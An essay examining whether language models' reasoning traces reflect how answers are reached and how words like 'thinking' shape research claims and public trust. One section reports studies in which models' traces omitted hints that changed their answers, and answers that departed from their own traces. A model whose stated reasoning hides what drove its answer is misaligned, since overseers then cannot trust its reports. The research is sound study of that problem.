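In their next experiment, the researchers gave every maze in the training data a trace from a different maze but kept its correct path. A model trained on these swapped traces described walls and starting points unrelated to the maze it was solving, and none of its traces was valid. It still solved 83.3 per cent of new mazes, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on answers alone solved only 10 per cent. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the proportion of swapped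 traces rose. They suspect that the traces have to be consistent, but not meaningful.

Rewarding correct paths did not reliably increase the share of valid traces either. One model, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, improved from solving 56.2 to 89.1 per cent of such mazes, but the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In the original model, that share stayed at about 97 or 98 per cent on familiar mazes.

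It is unclear why swapped traces help. The additional tokens may let the network do more computation, or learning to write the traces may teach it how grids work. Either way, tokens can improve answers without describing how the model found them. But a model trained on correct traces may still use them. Similarly, if we trained people to hum before every sum, that wouldn't show that people who write out long division ignore what they write.

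### Wrong facts and larger models

The mazes involve no ordinary language, so Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar test with English questions in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. One question asks where else a man worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The text supplied with it lists many jobs, including one at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace states how the two periods are related and quotes the museum job. To make wrong traces, the researchers substituted the wrong relation and irrelevant jobs but kept the right answer. One model trained on the wrong traces wrote that it needed the fact that the man had worked at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered with the museum.

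Two models with one to two billion weights did best on these questions about dates when trained on wrong traces. The larger model answered 63.9 per cent correctly after this training, compared with 52.9 per cent after training on correct traces and 60.3 per cent after training without traces. Training on correct traces worked best for questions that people had typed into a search engine, and both models did best without traces on a set of simple reasoning exercises. Kambhampati and colleagues emphasise the result for the questions about dates.

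With a model of eight billion weights, wrong traces gave the lowest score on the date questions too, at 79.3 per cent, compared with 82.0 per cent for correct traces and 82.9 per cent for no traces. Bhambri and colleagues say this confirms their conclusions, but the most surprising one, that wrong traces could be better than correct ones, does not hold for this model.

The maze results also changed when Valmeekam and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on a large amount of text. They trained both models in the table on mazes with branching corridors and no loops, then tested them on that kind and others.

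| Model and test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, familiar kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small model, open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar kind | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

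Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent. Qwen3-8B did better after training on swapped traces than before, when it solved 1.3 per cent of the familiar kind of maze. But the fairer comparison is with the same model trained only on answers. Compared with that model, Qwen3-8B did worse with swapped traces on four of the five kinds of maze the researchers tested, and better with correct traces on four.

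A model trained on a lot of text has probably learned that a conclusion should fit the sentences before it, while a model trained from scratch on swapped traces had no chance to learn that an answer should fit its trace. Reward training also differs from training on swapped traces because it uses traces that the model generated for the problem it is solving. Qwen3-8B hardly needed a trace for the familiar mazes, so its results are weak evidence about problems that it can't solve without one. The small models show that a trace can be useful and misleading at the same time, but not how often this happens in the most capable systems.

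### The "aha" token

DeepSeek presented an "aha moment" as one of the most impressive results of its training. In the published example, an early version of R1 stops partway through an algebra problem, writes that it has had an aha moment, and goes back over its steps. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" can mark a sudden change in mental state, whereas a model has no such state. They say the only difference on the next pass through the network is one additional token in the context.

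This leaves out the keys and values, two lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at every layer and that attention uses at later positions. Software usually stores these lists in a cache to avoid computing them again. With 60 layers and 1,000 numbers in each list, the cache holds 120,000 numbers per token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits.

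If we deleted the cache, the software could rebuild it from the text and the weights, apart from tiny rounding differences. Kambhampati and colleagues are therefore right that the model has no private memory independent of the text so far. But they are wrong to infer that it has no internal state that could change. While the network processes the algebra, its activity may represent that an earlier step was wrong, just as Claude's activity represented "spider" when the word appeared nowhere in the text. Later positions can read that result from the cache without recomputing it.

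They also look for the change only after the token. A person who says "aha" has usually made the discovery already, so we should look at the network's activity before the token too. One test would be to stop the trace at different points and make the model answer immediately. If 20 per cent of these early answers were right at first, but 80 per cent were right just before "aha", the word would mark a real change. If the improvement came only afterwards, "aha" might have worked as a cue, because people who write "wait" or "aha" often go on to correct themselves. If accuracy never improved, the word would have neither marked nor caused an improvement. DeepSeek's example alone is consistent with all three possibilities.

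### Why extra tokens help

Information in a transformer moves forward through the text and up through the layers, but it can't return to a lower layer within a single pass. A network with 60 layers can therefore carry out a chain of at most about 60 steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, even with the cache. Choosing a token lengthens the chain, because the choice depends on the top layer and the token then enters the network at the bottom. After 100 tokens, the chain can be about 6,000 steps long.

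Suppose a marble is under one of five cups, and a network must find it after a list of swaps. Without writing anything down, the network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and more for longer lists, but the network's number of layers is fixed. If the network writes down the marble's position after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that enough intermediate tokens let transformers solve problems like this at any length. Under a standard assumption in computer science, transformers with a fixed number of layers can't do so in one pass.

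The meaning of the tokens matters here, because "cup 3" is useful only if it identifies the cup the marble is under. A dot in its place would not help, though dots can help with other problems. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether a list contained three entries that summed to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, the networks could solve cases they couldn't solve by answering immediately, presumably because different positions can check different combinations in parallel. The networks needed special training to learn to use the dots this way.

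These results show what transformers can do with extra tokens, but they don't establish how a particular chatbot uses them. A paragraph in its trace might work like the notes about the cups, like the row of dots, or partly like both.

### Which sentences affect the answer

One way to find out is to change a sentence and see what happens to the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace off just before a sentence and had the model continue many times. They then compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. If p(a) is the share of answer a in the first group and q(a) its share in the second, the importance of the sentence is

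Σₐ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

The importance is zero if the answers don't change. Suppose the trace includes "The last email moves the meeting", and the answer is "Wednesday" in 80 per cent of the continuations and "Tuesday" in 20 per cent. If replacing that sentence with others changes the shares to 40 and 60 per cent, the importance is 0.4 × ln 0.5 + 0.6 × ln 3, or about 0.38.

In two models trained on R1's output, sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty affected the answers more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. The researchers sorted the sentences by meaning, so this is some evidence that the meaning of the English affects the answer. But the more influential kinds of sentence might simply come earlier, when more of the trace is still to follow. A plan might also influence the answer merely because writers who announce a method usually go on to use it,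 which would still be a use of the sentence's meaning, though a shallow one.

*Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often regenerate the content of a deleted sentence later in the trace, so a sentence may get a low score even if its content matters. The researchers therefore also measured what happens when that content stays out of the whole trace.

Kambhampati and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to research on how the tokens help the model itself. Still, if the effect of a sentence in a trace depends systematically on its meaning, the trace's readability is less likely to be only an accident of the training data.

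### What a trace leaves out

Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the earlier addition experiment, the model explained a sum after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. A trace is written before the answer and can affect it, but these results show that it can still omit something that influenced it.

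An assistant program might write two careful paragraphs about the emails and then choose Thursday because the user had hinted at it. We can test this by removing the hint and running the program again. If it now chooses Wednesday, the hint was decisive and the trace omitted it. The trace's account of the emails may still be accurate, and parts of it may have affected the wording of the reminder.

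An answer can also depart from a sound trace. In about 8 per cent of its attempts, the small model trained on correct maze traces wrote a trace that followed the rules of A\*, then gave a different path from the one found in the trace. Anyone who uses traces to oversee AI systems has to allow for both kinds of mismatch.

### Long traces and hard problems

Companies often describe longer traces as more thinking. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether length reflects difficulty by giving 100 grids without walls to a transformer trained on mazes. The A\* search algorithm needs very little work to solve such a grid, but the model found a valid path in only five. On some of the easiest grids, it kept generating tokens until it reached its limit of 32,000.

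On familiar mazes, by contrast, Valmeekam and colleagues found that trace length followed the length of the A\* search, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same order. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the correlation was 0.02. Both groups conclude that trace length depends more on how far a problem is from the training data than on how much computation it requires.

The experiments support this, but "difficulty" here means difficulty for A\*. The open grids were hard for the model, since it failed on 95 of them. A tourist who can't read the signs may wander around a small station for an hour, and the short route wouldn't mean she had made no effort. But a long trace isn't good evidence of effort, because a model that produces tokens until it reaches its length limit may just be repeating a pattern.

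In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared people with reasoning models on seven tasks. They found that problems on which the models generated more tokens also took people longer, and concluded that the amount of thinking a problem requires is similar for both.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) replied in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that this assumes the correlations are causal. Suppose we ask people and models to add columns of numbers. Both will take longer to add twenty numbers than three, whatever methods they use, because there is more to add. To show that the methods are similar, researchers would have to change something that affects one method and not another, such as the number of digits to carry, and see whether people and models slow down in the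 same places.

De Varda's result is consistent with the maze experiments. R1 and similar models were trained on an enormous variety of problems, so the tasks that psychologists give to people are probably more familiar to these models than an open grid was to the maze model. The critical tests are problems that are easy for people but unlike anything in a model's training data.

Longer traces are not always better, even when harder questions need more tokens. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) found that harder questions got longer traces on average, but that among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones did better. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1's accuracy on several problems from a difficult mathematics competition rose with trace length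 up to a point and then fell. When R1 multiplied numbers of more than twelve digits, it almost always failed, however long the trace. A long trace may be a sign that the model is stuck, just as a student who spends an hour on a ten-minute question often is.

### Whether traces mislead their readers

Kambhampati and colleagues also say that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers. They rely on *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The participants were high-school graduates who knew some science but probably not enough to solve problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each saw eight problems with R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. They were divided into groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw either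 the trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

The published figures don't support the claim about wrong answers. People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones, and people who also saw the trace accepted 54.0 per cent. The trace did raise acceptance of right answers, from 60.4 to 75.0 per cent. Even that result is uncertain because each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements.

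When participants in the study said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time, although about 44 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong. They may have accepted an answer because the trace convinced them, or called the trace helpful because they already believed the answer. An argument written only to defend the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers slightly, to 58.0 per cent. Arguments for and against the answer lowered it to 46.9 per cent, and people who saw them were still more willing to accept right answers than people who saw no explanation.

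Readers also don't find raw traces especially clear. Bhambri and colleagues had 100 people rate four kinds of trace for the questions about dates. R1's traces scored 3.31 on a five-point scale for how well they explained the model's conclusion, while short traces made by fixed rules scored 4.86. Yet most of the models they trained gave their most accurate answers with R1's traces and their least accurate with the rule-made ones. The traces most useful for training a model may therefore not be the ones that best explain its answers to readers.

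### Thinking on paper

Whether a trace counts as thinking depends partly on which sense of the word we use. In Dewey's step-by-step sense, the notes about the cups are thinking, since each is correct only because of the previous note and the next swap, but the swapped maze traces are not. A long trace from a chatbot may contain passages of both kinds, so "the model reasoned its way to Wednesday" can be true of one answer and false of another from the same program.

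If thinking means having conscious thoughts, a "hmm" or an "aha" in the tokens before an answer is poor evidence that a model is thinking, for the same reason that writing "I'm so pleased" is poor evidence that it feels pleasure.

Calling the tokens themselves thoughts is also odd. An accountant who works through a column of figures on paper needs the figures she writes down, and we might say she thinks on paper, but we don't usually call the ink a thought. Similarly, a model might solve a problem by writing, with some of the work done inside the network and some depending on the text it has produced. "The model worked it out in the trace" would then be a better description than "these are the model's thoughts", which implies that we can read everything that led to the answer.

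## How word choice changes research claims and readers' beliefs

Calling a model's intermediate tokens "thoughts" already makes a claim about them. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the American AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to programmers who gave parts of their programs mental names without showing that the parts deserved them. Unlike Dijkstra, he would accept a mental name if the programmer could justify it.

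### McDermott's renaming test

Programmers use "mnemonic" for a name that reminds them what a piece of code is for. McDermott called such a name a wishful mnemonic if it describes what the programmer hopes the code will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his main example, a researcher who names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND". The name doesn't change how the computer runs the loop, so it adds only a claim. McDermott warned that this researcher may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He suggested that the researcher call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

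Names in a program's data raise the same problem. A program of the 1970s might record that happiness is a state of mind like this:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

Anyone who reads IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) supplies her own knowledge of happiness, but the program has only two names and a link between them. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) quotes McDermott's suggestion of replacing STATE-OF-MIND with G1073, which gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073). He said this version "looks much more dubious". If we replace the other names as well, nobody can tell that the line is about happiness.

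McDermott also criticised the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous program from the 1950s. He thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. In a summary that shares the paper's title, Jocelyn Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

Renaming a part can't show that it lacks the ability its old name suggested. If an anatomist renamed the heart G0034, students who traced its valves and vessels would still find that it pumps blood. The new name removes the assumptions readers drew from the old one but leaves the evidence about what the part does. Functionalists should welcome this, because they think a state's role makes it a belief, whatever it is called.

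Some results about trained networks hold regardless of the words used to describe them. In the rhyming experiment, suppressing the "rabbit" feature would still have changed how the line ended if researchers had called the feature F17.

### From the name of a test to a headline

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, extended the complaint to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare systems. Researchers often name benchmarks, such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), after the abilities they hope to measure. By 2021 the best machines had outscored people on these two, and newspapers announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell thought the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the abilities in their names.

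The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) has "understanding" in its name. It consists of nine sets of questions. In one, the system is given two sentences and has to determine whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply "The actor danced". But a system could often get the right answer by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and two colleagues wrote pairs of sentences for which shortcuts like this one give the wrong answer. Models that had done well on the original questions got most of the new ones wrong.

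SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, has eight sets of questions. In January 2021 Microsoft reported that its model DeBERTa averaged 90.3 on it, against 89.8 for people, who in such comparisons are usually workers hired online. A writer can fairly shorten this to "outperformed humans on SuperGLUE". But if the writer then spells out the acronym and drops "evaluation", the result is a headline that Mitchell quotes, in which Microsoft's model "has outperformed humans in natural-language understanding". The claim became broader without anyone lying or gathering new evidence. If the benchmark had been called G0034, readers of the headline would have asked what G0034 was.

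Mitchell argues that such words mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even if researchers defend them as only shorthand, as the programmers in the Jargon File do. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, illustrates her point with a program that extracts information from texts. We naturally say that the program "reads" them, and may then believe without checking that it does something close to human reading.

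Her evidence about experts is weaker. She quotes David Silver, who led the research on the Go program AlphaGo, saying that "AlphaGo thought it would win" only towards the end of one game. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at every move, so Silver may have been reporting a number he could look up. IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages" is a better target for criticism, because it is much harder to say what would count as checking it.

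Present-day chatbots easily handle the examples about doctors and dancing actors, so her paper doesn't show what machines can do now. But researchers still name tests after mental abilities. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, define mentalization as inferring the beliefs and intentions of others to guide one's own choices. In one of their two games, the player is an employee who decides 150 times whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The researchers told the human players that the employer was a real person, but it was always a computer algorithm that adapted to the player's choices. GPT-5 did about as well as the people. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to more sophisticated opponents and did better than the people.

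The abstract reports clear "signatures of mentalizing" in language models. If we replace "mentalizing" with a meaningless label such as G0034, the finding is that some models choose well against an opponent that adapts to them. This is a real finding, and far better evidence than a program loop named UNDERSTAND. But the opponent had no beliefs or intentions in the sense that a person does, so the player only had to predict its choices. Sohail and colleagues warn that people and models may make the same choices through different processes. A journalist working quickly could still take their title to mean that machines read minds, and report that.

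### How "thinking" became a product name

In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of an OpenAI model rose from about 18 to 79 per cent. "Think" was part of an instruction, so researchers could use it without claiming that the model actually thought. The team also tried other wordings. Accuracy was 72 per cent with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" and 77 with "First,", but only about 58 with "Let's think". Most of the improvement evidently did not depend on the word "think".

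Companies then began to describe the models themselves as thinking. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which says the model "thinks before it answers". That December Google released an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and in March 2025 it introduced Gemini 2.5 as a family of "thinking models". Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) presented thinking as a mode users could switch on. By August 2025 OpenAI was offering a version of GPT-5 called GPT-5 Thinking.

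For programmers who build products on language models, "thinking" has an exact meaning. Anthropic let them set a "thinking budget" for Claude, a number of tokens that at first had to be at least 1,024. Customers pay for these tokens as they pay for the tokens in the answer. Programmers can use the term this way whether or not the model is thinking in any other sense.

A subscriber who sees "Thought for 12 seconds" above a reply has no such definition. She may take it to mean that the program was careful, or that it considered her problem as a friend would. Anthropic warned in its announcement that it did not know whether the displayed text truly represented what was going on in the model. But only a small share of the people who use the switch read announcements, and the switch is labeled only "thinking". The earlier study of trust in traces doesn't show how the label affects users, because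 it varied whether people saw a trace, not what the trace was called.

### Counting the words

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built a measure of how far a sentence treats a technology as a person. They hide the phrase that names the technology and have RoBERTa, a small language model trained to fill gaps, estimate which pronouns would fit. The score is

A = ln(P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

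If "The model" is hidden in the sentence "The model struggles with long words", RoBERTa might give "he", "she" and similar pronouns a total probability of 0.10 in its place, and "it" and similar pronouns 0.05. The score is the natural log of the first probability divided by the second, which here is ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. In a random sample of sentences about technology, the average was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she", so most of the sentences read like sentences about things.

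Cheng and colleagues scored anthropomorphism in the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and of about 55,000 papers in computational linguistics. In both collections, later years tended to have higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.63. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers. Headlines from nearly 14,000 news items that cited the papers scored higher than the abstracts, but did not rise significantly over time.

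To check the measure, two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores, and the sentences they considered anthropomorphic were more likely to have above-average scores. One of their high-scoring examples is "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". Its writer denies that the models think, but the sentence scores high because it is phrased like a sentence about a person, so a rising score is a poor guide to what researchers believe about their models.

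Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used the score to classify an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence about a system, network or model scores above zero. Among 158,847 computer science papers, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. For papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent.

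The "at least one" rule inflates these figures. If each sentence about the model has a 10 per cent chance of scoring above zero, an abstract has a 27 per cent chance of being counted if it contains three of these sentences and 41 per cent if it contains five. Authors who mention their model more often will therefore raise the count even if they describe it in the same way. The percentages also differ strangely between collections. Only 11 per cent of computational linguistics abstracts counted under the same rule in 2022, although Cheng and colleagues had found the highest average scores in papers about language. The trend within one collection is safer evidence than any single percentage.

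Ibrahim and Cheng believe that anthropomorphic words reflect assumptions that limit what researchers try. In their main example, people reason in words, so researchers had models write out their reasoning in words. Other researchers have since built a model that feeds its last internal state back into the network instead of turning it into a token, so some steps never become text. Their example of tokens is less convincing. They call it anthropomorphic to split text into words and parts of words, but few people see "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", and developers had an engineering reason, since bigger pieces make shorter sequences. Ibrahim and Cheng also grant that thinking of models as people has produced useful methods, including step-by-step prompting, and they want researchers to use alternatives alongside this approach. Counting words can't show whether anyone would have found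 those alternatives sooner with different language.

Explicitly mental language about AI seems to be rarer in news writing than its critics suppose. Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith published a study of mental verbs in November 2025. They searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for verbs such as "thinks", "knows" and "understands" near "AI" or "ChatGPT", according to Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It’s Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous*. News From The States reports that the researchers were surprised to find that writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. Even a verb such as "learns" did not always treat AI as a person in context. In a passage that SciTechDaily quotes, the researchers leave open whether rare uses might have "an outsized effect" on how people think about AI.

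A second news study, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, distinguishes presenting AI as an agent from describing it in mental terms, though both can be called "anthropomorphic". Of the articles mainly about language models, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8 per cent did so in explicitly mental terms. Articles mainly about language models made up 9.2 per cent of the AI coverage, so the explicitly mental ones were about 0.8 per cent of it. The distinction helps explain how headlines can score high on AnthroScore while mental verbs are rare. The verbs that most distinguished high-scoring sentences in the news included "beat" and "hire", which need a doer but imply little about a mind.

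### Experiments that change the description

Researchers have to give different people different descriptions of the same system to learn whether wording changes what readers believe. Freire and colleagues give some reason to expect an effect. They point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, which can encourage readers to assume that someone means the reported claim.

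In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and three colleagues tested whether describing a product in human terms changes how much people trust it. They asked 954 people which of two invented products they would trust more, and randomly assigned them to read descriptions with or without human terms. The human terms presented the system as a thinker, an agent or a communicator, or compared it to something biological. The contrast is roughly between "an assistant that understands your symptoms" and "a program that matches your symptoms to a list".

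Overall, people in the survey were no more likely to trust products described in human terms. Some combinations of product and wording seemed to matter, and age was the only demographic characteristic associated with a preference for one kind of description. People explained their choices by mentioning things like how much was at stake, or by saying they had picked the lesser of two evils. The overall result is evidence against a large general effect of wording on first impressions. It is weaker evidence about people who use a product every day, because nobody in the survey could try the products or find out that one had made a mistake.

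Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor (2025) studied how wording affects blame in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. Participants read a short story in which a program called Dr. AI gives dangerous health advice. The story presented the program as an agent in one version and as an instrument in the other. Participants then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

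People with little experience of AI held the program more responsible when the story presented it as an agent, but people with more experience did not. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one in the less experienced group would turn up about three times in a hundred (p ≈ 0.03), so the evidence is modest and the result needs repeating. Petersen and Almor think experience protects people by making them anthropomorphise less. But they could assign only the wording at random, and people who have used a lot of AI probably differ from others in age, education and much else, which might explain the result instead. Participants rated the program and the company separately, so they could blame the program more without blaming the company less.

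A bolder description can change people's beliefs more. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told 310 people that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then had them talk to it about mental health. Some used a chatbot that ran on a language model and others used a version of ELIZA, but each type of chatbot was the same regardless of what people had been told. People who believed that the chatbot cared found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with the language model than with ELIZA. But these people had heard an explicit claim about motives, which is very different from reading the verb "understands" in an advertisement.

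### The ELIZA effect and the system's own style

A different line of research, on how a system's replies affect the people who talk to it, began with ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum's program searched each message for keywords and rearranged the user's words around them. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", it could pick out "you" and "me", keep the word between them and print "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question, without showing any knowledge of the world.

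In 1966 Weizenbaum expected ELIZA's magic to crumble once someone explained the program in plain language, but he later became less confident of this. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, was among the users who asked him to leave the room. This is now the standard example of the ELIZA effect, but it is ambiguous because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and few think the diary understands. Weizenbaum also called the therapist script DOCTOR, so users' impressions could have come from the name as well as the replies.

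Later experiments separate these influences better. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people in the United States use what looked like a language model. They varied whether it spoke its answers as well as printing them, and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". People who heard the voice saw the system as more human and rated its information as more accurate. The pronoun "I", which critics complain about most, had less effect than the voice. It led people to rate the information as more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested.

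Human phrasing can also make people more careful. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed most of them answers from an invented search engine. When the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. The difference between the two phrasings could be due to chance, so this doesn't prove that "I" works better. But it gives reason not to assume that a system that talks like a person always makes people too trusting. A phrase such as "I'm not sure" may be false as a report of a mental state and still give users a more accurate idea of how reliable the answer is.

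### Attributing intelligence, attributing experience

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people how capable they thought a language model was of various mental states, including consciousness. The participants then made a series of decisions and could revise each one after seeing advice from a language model. The researchers did not vary the model's description or style.

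People who credited the model with more intelligence, such as the ability to reason and plan, took its advice much more often, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, took its advice somewhat less. The researchers also found strong evidence that people who attributed more consciousness to the model did not take more of its advice. It is therefore too crude to say that anthropomorphism increases trust, since people who say that a model reasons and people who say that it has feelings both use mental vocabulary but may treat its advice in opposite ways.

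These are correlations, because researchers didn't assign people to believe that the model was intelligent. Months of good answers from ChatGPT, for example, could have led people both to believe this and to take the model's advice. In that case, calling it intelligent would be a reasonable summary of their experience, and following its advice would be sensible. Trust is a mistake only when it exceeds the system's reliability. To check this, researchers have to compare how often people take the advice with how often it is right.

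If wording affects reliance, it probably does so in two stages, first changing which abilities people attribute to the system and then, through that attribution, changing what they do. Inie and colleagues tested whether wording changes what people say they would trust, and Colombatto and colleagues measured whether attributing abilities to a system correlates with taking its advice. To test both stages together, researchers would have to vary the wording, measure the attributions, and record whether people follow good and bad advice.

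### People who describe themselves as language models

In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". He was joking about the critics' name for language models, but he was also applying a description of machines to people. Dijkstra had predicted in 1985 that using mental words for machines would lead to describing people as machines. Psychologists' term for this, "mechanomorphism", dates from 1948.

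In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) gives that name to "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". He thinks it could spread in two ways. People may reason by analogy that if a model can talk like a person, perhaps a person thinks like a model. The vocabulary of language models is also common now, so people can call a false memory a hallucination or attribute a habit to their training data. The analogy is a poor argument, because two systems can produce similar sentences by different means. But he accepts that people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and that saying so isn't necessarily biased.

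He describes several harms that might follow. An employer who thinks of staff as producers of text may find it natural to replace them with a cheaper producer. A doctor may give too much weight to what a patient says and miss how ill she looks. If people come to see a person's action as output from earlier input, they may stop asking what her reasons were or whether she should apologise.

All of this is still a proposal. Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has, and that some of the risks may turn out to be negligible.

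In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill report five studies of how people responded to robots or virtual assistants with different abilities. When a machine seemed to have social and emotional abilities, people credited it with a more humanlike mind. They then judged human employees to be less human and were more willing to treat them badly. A machine with only cognitive abilities did not have this effect. The studies did not test word choice, because they varied what the machines could do rather than how they were described. They also did not measure whether people came to think that minds work by predicting tokens.

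To measure LLMorphism, a researcher would have to distinguish beliefs from figures of speech. The same difficulty arises when someone says that a model "thought" the meeting was on Tuesday. A woman who gets a colleague's name wrong and says "Sorry, I hallucinated that" may have no theory of her own mind. A researcher would learn more by asking her whether a person can know something without being able to put it into words, then asking again after she has worked with a chatbot for a month.

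## Replacement vocabularies and what each one costs

A good replacement for "The model thought the meeting was on Tuesday" would still lead a colleague to look for an outdated email and check the room booking, without leading her to expect the program to remember being corrected.

### Describing the output

The most cautious proposals describe only what the program produced. According to Freire and colleagues, Mitchell recommends replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with a statement that its output contains the answer. Our sentence becomes "The output contained the wrong day." That wording is true whether the program relied on the old email or the sampler drew an unlikely token, so it gives the colleague no particular reason to check the room.

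Using Inie and colleagues' phrase "probabilistic automation", we would write "The probabilistic automation system sent a reminder for Tuesday." This wording warns readers that such systems make mistakes, but it may also suggest that a reminder for the wrong day was bad luck. If the network gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.95, running the program again will probably produce the same reminder.

We could instead report the probability: "Given these emails, the network gave 'Tuesday' a probability of 0.95." That shows "Tuesday" wasn't an unlikely sample, but it covers only one token in one reminder. We would need more numbers for the room booking and for the warning to people who are away that day. "The model thought the meeting was on Tuesday" lets us predict the reminder, the booking and the warning.

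Freire and colleagues also suggest that researchers make themselves the subject of the sentence, as in "We gave the program seven emails, and its reminder had the wrong day." This credits people with what they did. But Freire and colleagues warn that saying a model "was trained" instead of "learned" achieves little if the writer still leaves out the developers, the data and the design choices.

### Shanahan's advice

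Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, allows more in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He thinks it is harmless to say that a phone thinks we're in the car park or that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. Our sentence is riskier by this test, since people do tell chatbots to do that.

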